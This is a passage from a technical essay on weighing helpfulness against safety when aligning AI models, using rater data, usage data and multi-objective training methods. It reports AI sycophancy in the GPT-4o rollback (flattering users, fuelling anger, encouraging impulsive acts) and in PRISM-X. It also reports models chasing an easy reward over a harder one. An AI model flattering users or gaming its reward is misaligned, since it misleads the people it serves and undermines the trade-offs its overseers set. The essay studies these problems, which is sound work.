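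If the app gave weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety instead, a point of safety would be worth only 0.125 points of helpfulness. Careless clicking couldn't explain that difference, because it shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the usage data would reflect a different trade-off from the ratings.

The helpfulness weight is 0.4 in both cases, so comparing it with the raters' 0.8 would not show which case holds. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers about such comparisons in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*.

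### Fitting one model to both sources

Transport researchers have a similar problem. They have surveys in which people choose between hypothetical journeys, and records of journeys people really made. Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, describe a solution that Ben-Akiva and Morikawa developed in 1990. Both sources share the same weights, but one of them has its own scale:

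value to a rater = helpfulness weight × helpfulness + safety weight × safety

value to a user = scale × (helpfulness weight × helpfulness + safety weight × safety)

Multiplying weights of 0.8 and 0.4 by a scale of 0.5 gives the app's weights of 0.4 and 0.2, but no single scale would give 0.4 and 0.05. The sources must share at least two attributes, because with only one, a different scale could explain any difference between their weights.

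A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the shared weights fit well enough:

1. Fit each source separately and add up the two log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded choices.
2. Fit the joint model to both sources and note its log-likelihood, which can't be higher than the sum from step 1.
3. Double the difference. With two attributes, separate fitting takes four weights and the joint model takes two weights and a scale, so the joint model has one parameter fewer. A result above 3.84 then rejects equal rates at the 5% level.

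Suppose the true rates are 0.5 and 0.125, a fourfold difference, and the attribute differences are uncorrelated and typically about one point. With 1,000 choices from each source, the result would be around 3.5, so the test would often miss the difference between the rates. With 10,000 usage choices, the result would be around 13.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence when there are few ratings. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a gap would matter and calculate an interval for the difference. With 1,000 ratings and 10,000 usage choices, the interval would be about ±0.22 even if both estimates were 0.5. A company that could tolerate a gap of 0.2 would need at least 1,500 ratings to rule out a larger one. If the rates match, combining 1,000 ratings with 10,000 usage choices cuts the standard error of the rate from 0.10 to 0.05.

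Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, checked the test on artificial survey and market choices, for which they knew the true preferences. They set it to reject 10% of the time when the two sources agreed. It failed in two ways:

- When both sources overstated the value of an attribute by about the same amount, the test rejected only 12% of the time. If users and raters both mistake a confident tone for accuracy, their exchange rates will match and both will be wrong.
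- When all the market choices came from a single set of products, the test rejected 81% of the time although the preferences were identical. Everyone had faced the same unmeasured features, so the choices were not independent. Thousands of users comparing the same few answers would cause the same problem.

Repeated choices by one person aren't independent either, and *Combining RP and SP data* points this out as a weakness of the usual joint method. A researcher can resample whole users, and whole pairs if many users judged the same ones, then refit the model each time and see how much the difference between the two rates varies.

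Noise can also vary within a source. In a Dutch survey about train services, Bradley and Daly found that the scale fell to about a quarter of its starting value by the fifteenth choice, probably because people got tired. In a Swedish survey, 302 bus commuters ranked nine services, and they ordered the worst options much less carefully than the best. With a single scale for all ranks, changing buses was as bad as 0.59 of a 20% fare rise. With a separate scale for each rank, the figure was 1.07, so ignoring the uneven noise had distorted the exchange rate. Clicks from the end of a long session may therefore need their own scale.

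### Why the rates may differ

Few users react to messages, and those who do may not be typical. In Meta's assistant, only about one message in a thousand got a heart. Suppose that in the divided population, people who ignore safety react three times as often as people who weigh it equally with helpfulness. Those who ignore safety then supply three quarters of the data, and the pooled rate falls from about a half to about a quarter. Giving every user the same total weight would correct this if everyone reacted occasionally, but it can't account for people who never react.

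Users also can't respond to differences they don't notice. The woman with the sore back may not know that an answer has left out an important warning. Suppose users care about safety as much as raters do but notice only a quarter of the difference in safety between two answers. Their estimated safety weight would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 and their exchange rate from 0.5 to 0.125, just as if they cared less about safety. Asking some users to score the safety of the answers would distinguish the two explanations. If users care as much as raters but notice less, a regression on their own scores would give a rate of about 0.5.

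Harm to other people is different, because users may see it and still ignore it when choosing. Someone who asks for a fake restaurant review benefits from it even though it misleads the restaurant's customers. Better information would not make this user's choices reflect the customers' interests.

What people want in the moment can also conflict with what they want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. This may make things worse for a guest who wanted to stop eating, although refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

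In their model of a media feed, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. The average session is then

1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

items long. The first part is the items that system 2 wanted, and the second is the extra ones. Suppose each wanted item is worth 2 to system 2, extra items are worth nothing, and every item costs 1 in time:

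| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Very tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 14 | −4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

Both temptation and value lengthen sessions, so session length alone can't show whether the user is better off. The user of the very tempting feed would see that visiting wasn't worth it and quit, just after the platform had recorded its longest sessions. Return visits are better evidence in this model because system 2 decides whether to come back. But they are a late sign of harm, since the user of the more tempting feed still comes back after losing three quarters of the benefit.

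The model fits companion chatbots better than it fits a single question about ibuprofen. It also assumes that only system 2's preferences count, and a company would have to decide for itself whether to accept that.

Finally, the deployed model limits what users can compare. If it always tells people to see a pharmacist, researchers can't tell from the logs what anyone would give up for that advice. People who found the assistant too cautious may also have left, so their choices would be missing from the data.

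### The case for usage data

Raters also lack some information that users have. The woman with the sore back has to decide whether to take the drug, while a paid rater reading the same answers never learns whether the advice worked. Users can also react to results, such as code that fails when they run it.

Usage data also comes from real requests, including the medical, legal and financial questions that the raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to skip. Paid raters may also differ from the people who use the product. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

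Surveys can also change people's priorities by drawing attention to particular attributes. Helveston and colleagues conclude from earlier research that neither surveys nor market choices are a gold standard, and that people may care more or less about an attribute in a survey than when they spend their own money. *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses* studied yoghurt buyers in the Netherlands and found that ratings and choices by the same people gave significantly different estimates. But the differences between individuals were strongly correlated across the two methods, so ratings may show fairly well who cares more about an attribute while giving the wrong average rate.

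### Ratings and behaviour in PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* compares ratings with behaviour for AI models. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to try four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings (pooled training);
- the same model after training on those ratings with a small set of learned numbers for each person (personalised training);
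- a generic Llama model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose prompt described the participant.

Each person had four rounds of conversation, one for each of PRISM's three kinds of topic and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from all four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to the four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The researchers also recorded which model each person wrote to first after the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each.

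The table compares each model with the generic one. An asterisk marks differences that the study could not distinguish from zero.

| Measure | Pooled training | Personalised training | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, out of 100 | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 |
| Odds of ranking first | × 1.60 | × 1.70 | × 0.80 |
| Weekly price | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |
| Odds that the person wrote to it first | × 1.06* | × 1.14 | × 1.11* |
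| Characters the person wrote | +6* | +13 | +1* |

Ratings, rankings and prices all put the models in the same order. Behavioural data picked out the personalised model, but didn't show that people liked pooled training or disliked the prompted model. A company that relied on behavioural data would have missed both the improvement and the failure, though both were clear.

In individual rounds, ratings and prices agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time. Behaviour agreed with these explicit measures only about 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. People weren't perfectly consistent even when asked directly. Their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one in 68.8% of rounds.

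Users writing more could even be a sign of trouble. Conversations with an error message after the first reply got ratings 8.5 points lower but had 1.85 more messages from users. Longer conversations also have more chances for an error, so the errors did not necessarily cause the extra messages.

These results probably understate how informative behaviour can be. People were told to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion, so they had less room to show a preference than in ordinary use. Two of the models had also learned from PRISM ratings, so ratings were the measure most likely to favour those models. The prices have a weakness too, because no one had to pay them or received a subscription.

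Personalised training added little to pooled training. It raised the average rating by 1.46 points, and the difference in rankings was not significant. The 10-cent increase in weekly price was of borderline significance. This is mildly reassuring for a company that wants one exchange rate for its whole product, although participants may have had too few PRISM ratings each for the model to learn much about them.

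More worryingly, people rewarded sycophancy as well as specificity. GPT-5.4 scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training on ratings had made the models more specific (+0.46 points), but also more sycophantic (+0.50) and more inclined to act like a friend (+0.63). With length held constant, ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity and 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. By these weights, people would give up nearly half a point of specificity for one more point of sycophancy. The researchers worry that models trained this way could, over months or years, deepen emotional dependence and distort people's expectations of disagreement.

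So the conflict between what people want in the moment and what they want on reflection affects ratings as well as usage. A paid rater who has just spent two minutes with a flattering model is in much the same position as a user about to press thumbs-up.

Participants found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn from their ratings than from their full chat history, scoring the two at about 73 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. They found chat history useful but thought it left them less control.

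### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has described what can happen when user reactions are used in training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

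OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favour agreeable answers. The account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-based reward, and OpenAI says memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

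Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results looked good, and so did most of its other evaluations, but none of those other evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

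The user test could not expose a bias that it shared with the training signal. Two sources can agree because they are wrong in the same way, which is the first failure that Helveston and colleagues found. Comparing thumbs ratings with side-by-side choices would have had the same weakness, so a useful check needs a source likely to have different errors.

OpenAI still considers thumbs-down feedback valuable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

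### Correcting usage data with a small rated sample

When usage data and ratings imply different weights for some values, a company can still use both. Helveston and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to fit shared weights for the attributes on which the two sources match and separate weights for the others.

With only two attributes, a researcher can't tell which one is causing the disagreement. Usage weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety could mean that users put too little weight on safety or too much on helpfulness. A third attribute helps:

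| Attribute | Weight in ratings | Weight in usage | Usage weight divided by rating weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Helpfulness and brevity both fit a scale of 0.5, so safety is probably the exception. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real requests from the logs, with users' permission, and include conversations in which nobody reacted. Sample enough medical and other high-stakes requests to analyse them separately.
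2. Collect side-by-side choices from users, and have raters choose between the same pairs. Otherwise the rates may differ only because the requests do.
3. Have the same people score both answers in every pair on every attribute, without seeing which one won or where the choice came from.
4. Fit the joint model, then free one attribute at a time and see whether the fit improves. Share the weights of attributes whose rates agree within the gap chosen in advance.
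5. For the remaining attributes, take the weights from the ratings alone.
6. Repeat the comparison with new ratings whenever the assistant changes substantially.

It helps if some of the raters are also people in the usage data. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) proves that when survey answers and real choices come from the same people, the survey answers can correct for hidden tastes that influence both the options people face and what they choose. This works even if the survey answers are biased, as long as they capture those tastes. For example, users who care about safety may ask more medical questions, and their survey answers would help separate the influence of that concern from the effect of the AI's responses. When the surveys and choices come from different people, the data generally give only a range for the effect.

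A language model is a poor substitute for the rated sample. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated each participant by ranking the transcripts of that person's conversations. It picked the person's favourite model only 40% of the time, although its rankings, combined across participants, put the models in nearly the same order as the group did.

The procedure improves the estimates of some exchange rates much more than others. With 1,000 ratings, the rate between brevity and helpfulness has a standard error of about 0.09, and adding 10,000 usage choices cuts this to about 0.05. The rate between safety and helpfulness has a standard error of about 0.10, and adding more usage choices does not reduce it. Safety is one of the values that need correcting, so its weight still depends on the 1,000 ratings.

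The company could instead estimate a correction factor. If ratings give a rate of 0.5 and usage gives 0.125, the factor is 4, so a later usage rate of 0.10 would suggest a true rate of 0.40. But the factor is no more precise than the ratings behind it. With 1,000 ratings, its standard error is at least 0.8. The factor also has to stay constant, and it may not, because users probably notice unsafe advice more easily in some subjects than in others. The company could check whether the factor holds in a second rated sample, separately for each kind of request.

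This kind of correction suits qualities that users can judge as they read, such as length, format, tone, clarity and whether the answer deals with the request. For these, a few hundred ratings may be enough to detect a large distortion, and usage data can then supply much of the precision. Safety is a mixed case because users notice refusals and warnings, and LMArena's voters strongly disfavored refusals, but users often can't tell when a warning is missing.

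People who know what users don't, or who represent those affected, have to rate the sample for factual errors, hidden dangers and harm to others. A pharmacist should score the ibuprofen answers for safety, and people choosing between the answers should see those scores, or they will repeat the users' mistakes. Raters judging flattery need time to reflect. A week later, the company could show people two answers from their own conversations, one flattering and one plain, and ask which they would rather have had.

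## Using estimated exchange rates to train a model

The company estimates that its raters value a point of safety at half a point of helpfulness, and it can use this estimate in training in three ways. It can fix the weights in advance and train a model to maximise the weighted total, maximise helpfulness while keeping safety above a minimum, or train one model that accepts different weights with each request. All three methods need separate information about helpfulness and safety, either as reward scores or as people's choices on each value.

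### Matching the units

The estimated rate applies to points on the raters' scales, but reward models have their own scales. Suppose the company rescales both rewards to run from 0 to 1, and its answers cover all four points of the helpfulness scale but only two points of the safety scale. One unit of helpfulness reward then equals four rating points, and one unit of safety reward equals two. If the company weighted the rescaled rewards by 0.8 and 0.4, each attribute would have a weight of 0.2 per rating point, and the model would learn to trade them one for one. The correct weights are 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for helpfulness and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for safety.

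To find the conversion, the company can run its reward models on a few hundred answers that people have already scored and see how many rating points a unit of reward corresponds to.

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, warns that a reward whose scores vary widely can dominate a weighted sum even when the other rewards have substantial weights. This is a problem if the rewards are in the wrong units, but if the units are right, it is usually what raters want, since a three-point gap in safety should count for more than a gap of a tenth of a point in helpfulness.

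### Fixed weights

Meta's researchers chose the weights by hand in their experiment with hearts, using 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. An estimated exchange rate would replace that choice, but the training algorithm can still change the rate.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each request. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose two answers are each rewarded on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. The other gets +0.71 whether it passes one test or both.

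They fix this by standardising each reward separately within the group, multiplying by the weights and adding the results. An answer that passes one test now gets +0.71, and one that passes both gets +1.41. Finally, they rescale the totals across the whole batch of requests. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this method raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, and kept more answers short.

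However, separate standardisation changes the exchange rate from request to request. Suppose that among the answers to a request for a birthday poem, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1 and safety only 0.25. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, a point of helpfulness still counts for 0.8, but a point of safety counts for 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6. A point of safety is then worth two points of helpfulness, four times the half point that raters want, on a request where safety hardly matters. Ordinary GRPO keeps the ratio unchanged because it divides the whole total by one number. A company that uses the newer method should therefore measure the trade-off in the finished model instead of assuming that it matches the weights.

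Liu and colleagues also found that weights may fail to set priorities when one reward is much easier to get than another. The model tends to optimize the easy reward, sometimes even when the harder one has a far larger weight. They suggest giving the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. For example, an answer that scores below 2 on safety might get no reward for helpfulness. This suits raters who won't accept less than a minimum level of safety, however helpful the answer, but it would misrepresent raters who would trade some of that safety for enough helpfulness.

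### Frontiers that bend inward

Suppose the company can produce three models. One gains a point of helpfulness and no safety, one gains a point of safety and no helpfulness, and a balanced model gains 0.4 points of each. The balanced model is on the frontier because neither of the others is better on both values. But if the two weights add up to 1, its score is always 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model.

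*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains this geometrically. For any pair of weights, results with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Maximising the total moves the line outward to the last point where it touches the frontier. That point can't be on a part that bends inward, because the line reaches points on either side later. The paper proposes changing the weights during training to reach results on those parts. *One Model for All* (2026) notes that algorithms for tracing the full frontier require too much computation to use on models with billions of parameters.

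If raters really have a fixed rate of one half, missing the balanced model does no harm. They value the three models at 1, 0.5 and 0.6, so they prefer the most helpful one anyway. Missing it matters when raters have a threshold or diminishing returns, or when the company uses a rule that protects the worst-off group.

It is also unclear how often the problem arises. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) prove in *SURF* that every point on the frontier can be reached with some set of weights when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their proof assumes that training can freely adjust the probability of every response. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. A system that picks one of the two extreme models at random for each request gains 0.5 of each value on average, which is better than the balanced model.

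But half of that system's users get no gain in safety, so averages can hide an inward bend among individual answers. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem at that level, where using a weighted score to pick answers for the training set selects only extreme ones. Its method instead draws a line in the direction of the desired balance and picks high-quality answers close to it.

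### Limits

The company can select the balanced model by setting a minimum for safety. If it maximises helpfulness but requires a safety gain of at least 0.4, the most helpful model doesn't qualify, and the balanced model is more helpful than the safest one.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, describe a method of this kind called MOPO. It works directly from people's choices on each value. It maximises the probability that the model's answer beats a comparison answer on the main value, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For every other value, the probability of winning must stay above a limit. Leaving out the penalty, the algorithm maximises

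main win probability + λ × (safety win probability − limit)

Training raises the multiplier λ while the model is less safe than the limit requires, and lowers it when the model is safer than required. So λ acts as a weight on safety, and every limit implies an exchange rate.

A company can use this to check whether a limit is reasonable. Suppose training can add up to one point of helpfulness or one point of safety, and the frontier between these extremes is a quarter-circle. If the company requires a safety gain of 0.8, helpfulness rises by 0.6. At that point, gaining more safety requires giving up helpfulness at a rate of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 points per point of safety, over two and a half times what the raters would give up. A limit of 0.45 would match the raters' rate. In MOPO itself, λ compares probabilities of winning, so the company would first have to convert λ into rating points.

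In the published experiments, Agnihotri and colleagues regularly reset each limit to a fixed fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved, because nobody knows the right values in advance. They don't derive the limits from anyone's exchange rate. They also apply each limit to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of performance, because a model that seems to meet a limit on a finite dataset may miss it in use.

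They trained a model called Zephyr for three values at once. Reward models scored the results on normalised scales:

| Training method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Harmlessness alone | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| DPO with weighted rewards | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM, with weights set at run time | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

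MOPO beat weighted DPO on all three values, but PARM was more harmless than MOPO. With two values on Llama 3.1 8B, MOPO scored 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.46 for harmlessness, while weighted DPO scored 0.32 and 0.33. These results show that limits can work well, although people didn't judge the answers.

A limit on an average allows bad individual answers. In a test that restricted answer length, average lengths stayed within the required range, but some individual answers may not have. A company that wants every answer to meet a minimum level of safety needs a threshold in the reward for each answer.

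### Weights set at run time

Training a separate model for every exchange rate would be expensive, so Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train one model to follow weights written into its prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps:

1. Draw random weights that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and put them at the start of the request.
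2. Have the model write two answers.
3. Score each answer with separate reward models, rescaled to run from about 0 to 1, and add up the weighted scores.
4. Treat the answer with the higher total as the preferred one and train on the pair with DPO.

In the running example, assuming equal units, weights of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.67 and 0.33 when scaled to add up to 1. MO-ODPO rounds weights to one decimal place, which gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a rate of 0.43, well inside the interval from 0.31 to 0.69.

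Gupta and colleagues tested eleven settings on two tasks: giving helpful and harmless answers, and summarising Reddit posts. MO-ODPO had a better frontier than all but one of the other methods. The exception, which merged two specialist models, scored higher on each value alone but produced worse compromises between them. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the answers, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than its competitors'.

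The model's behaviour depends heavily on how the random weights are drawn. With too many extreme weights, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless but not to balance the two. On the summarising task, too many middling weights made its answers nearly the same at every setting. Gupta and colleagues warn that weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them", so setting the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 does not prove that the model makes that trade.

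With adjustable weights, the company could use one model to serve both the raters who ignore safety and those who weigh it equally. It would still have to decide how low any user may set the safety weight.

### How precise the rate needs to be

On the quarter-circle frontier, each point of helpfulness counts as 1 and each point of safety as 0.5. The table shows what happens when the company trains on the wrong rate.

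| Rate used in training | Helpfulness gained | Safety gained | Attainable value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 5.7% |
| 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 (true rate) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5.1% |

For any rate r, the best point on this frontier gains 1/√(1 + r²) of helpfulness and r/√(1 + r²) of safety. Using a rate from the interval given by 1,000 ratings, 0.31 to 0.69, therefore loses at most about 1.3% of the value at the best point. Nearly four times as many ratings would bring that loss below 0.4%, which may not be worth the money. Small errors matter little because moving slightly from the best point gains almost as much of one value as it loses of the other. Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss, as Brennan and colleagues also derive for their own measure of loss.

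The average doesn't show the large differences in safety, though. Training on 0.125, the rate from the app's distorted usage data, loses under 6% of value but almost three quarters of the safety gain. Raters who weigh safety and helpfulness equally would lose 21% of the value they could have had, compared with 5% if the company trained on 0.5.

On a straight frontier, by contrast, an error in the exchange rate matters only if it changes which end of the line training favors. Suppose training can add 0.6 points of helpfulness, one point of safety, or any mixture along the line between them, so each point of safety means giving up 0.6 points of helpfulness. Any rate below 0.6 leads to the most helpful model, so training on 0.125 gives the same result as training on the raters' rate of 0.5. Training on 0.69 leads to the safest model, which raters value at 0.5 instead of 0.6, a loss of 17%. If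 each point of safety meant giving up only 0.2 points of helpfulness, training on 0.125 would be the harmful error, with a loss of 60%.

The company should therefore look at its frontier before paying for more ratings. Jiang and colleagues show that a small change in weights can move a model far along some parts of a frontier and hardly at all along others. Their method trains models at several weights, measures the gaps between the results and picks new weights to fill the larger gaps. The company could start more cheaply by training three models, at weights of 0.31, 0.5 and 0.69. If people score all three about the same on both values, a more precise exchange rate would make little difference.

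### Conflicts that training can remove

Moving the frontier of what the model can achieve out by 6% would make up for the whole loss from training on an exchange rate of 0.125, so improving the frontier may be worth more than refining the rate. Part of the apparent conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from the training data.

As described earlier, Huang and colleagues blame prompts that call for only one quality. To fix this, they take requests that get unhelpful answers and merge each with a request of a different kind. The model writes several answers to each merged request. They then pair the most helpful safe answer, as the preferred one, with the least helpful unsafe answer, as the rejected one. The preferred answer is therefore safer and usually more helpful, so these pairs teach the model to improve on both values but not how to trade one against the other.

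In a test on mixed training data, the resulting model gave harmless answers 96.5% of the time and won 79.1% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 95.0% and 69.1% for MO-ODPO. The new data therefore raised the helpfulness win rate by ten percentage points with no loss of safety.

But the harmlessness test used harmful requests and the helpfulness test used ordinary ones, so a model that could tell the two apart perfectly might score 100% on both. The results show that training had made models needlessly unhelpful, but they don't show that helpfulness and harmlessness no longer conflict in a question about ibuprofen.

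Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, find another removable cause. When engineers train a model separately for each value and add the resulting changes together, the changes can interfere with each other. The researchers penalise statistical dependence between the changes during training, then try many combinations of them and keep those on the frontier.

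### Learning trade-offs by selection

Brennan and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that agents could learn trade-offs without anyone estimating weights. In their model, many copies of an agent face the same situation and choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. People reward one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce. The agent counts how often people have rewarded each action in that kind of situation and chooses in the same proportions. If people never reward breaking a rule, the agent's probability of breaking it falls towards zero, however valuable the task.

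The simulation covered 144 situations, and in 60 of them people never rewarded the task. The best fixed weights had a loss, measured as missed population growth, of 0.074. The learning agent's loss fell below that after about nine encounters with each situation and reached 0.005 after about 139.

Copying people's proportions helps a population of agents survive, but it may not be best for users. In the running example, 77% of raters choose ibuprofen answer A, so an assistant that always gave A would match a random rater's choice 77% of the time. An assistant that gave A only 77% of the time would match 65% of the time. The basic method also needs experience of each situation and uses a preset guess in new ones. The researchers have tested it in simulations and small neural networks, and propose an experiment on a language model. For now, it is an interesting alternative to fixed weights,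 but it does not replace estimating rates.

### Checking the trained model

Asking people whether they prefer the new model is a weak test of the rate. On the quarter-circle frontier, raters would choose a model trained on 0.5 over one trained on 0.125 only about 51% of the time, and detecting that would take around 6,000 comparisons. Fresh conflict pairs are more informative:

1. Sample new requests and have the trained model write several answers to each. A model with adjustable weights can write one answer at 0.8 and 0.2 and another at 0.5 and 0.5.
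2. Have people score the answers, select varied conflict pairs and collect choices, using the same mix of raters as before.
3. Fit the regression again and compare the new rate with the old one.
4. Have the same raters judge a few hundred of the original pairs, to see whether the raters have changed or the answers have.

With 1,000 comparisons in each round, sampling error will hide shifts much smaller than 0.3.

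Successful training can itself change the exchange rate. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, the weight on one more point of safety is 0.8 − 0.2 × safety. If the average safety score rises from 2 to 3, that weight falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the exchange rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Further training at the old rate would make the assistant too cautious. Putting the whole curve into the reward is better than switching to 0.25, because that rate would be wrong as soon as safety scores changed again.

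The company should also check whether the model trades helpfulness for safety at the rate raters want. It can train a second version with slightly more weight on safety and have people score both versions' answers. If the safer version loses 0.3 points of helpfulness for each point of safety it gains, and raters would give up 0.5, the company should increase the weight on safety. This comparison uses only human scores, so it also catches mistakes in the reward models' units.

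The model needs another check after any later training, even training unrelated to safety. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, networks that had learned to follow rules then went through training that rewarded only finishing tasks. After encountering each situation an average of 3.5 times in this training, networks that didn't revisit their earlier experience broke the rules over 97% of the time. A network that kept replaying that experience broke them 12% of the time after 21 encounters.
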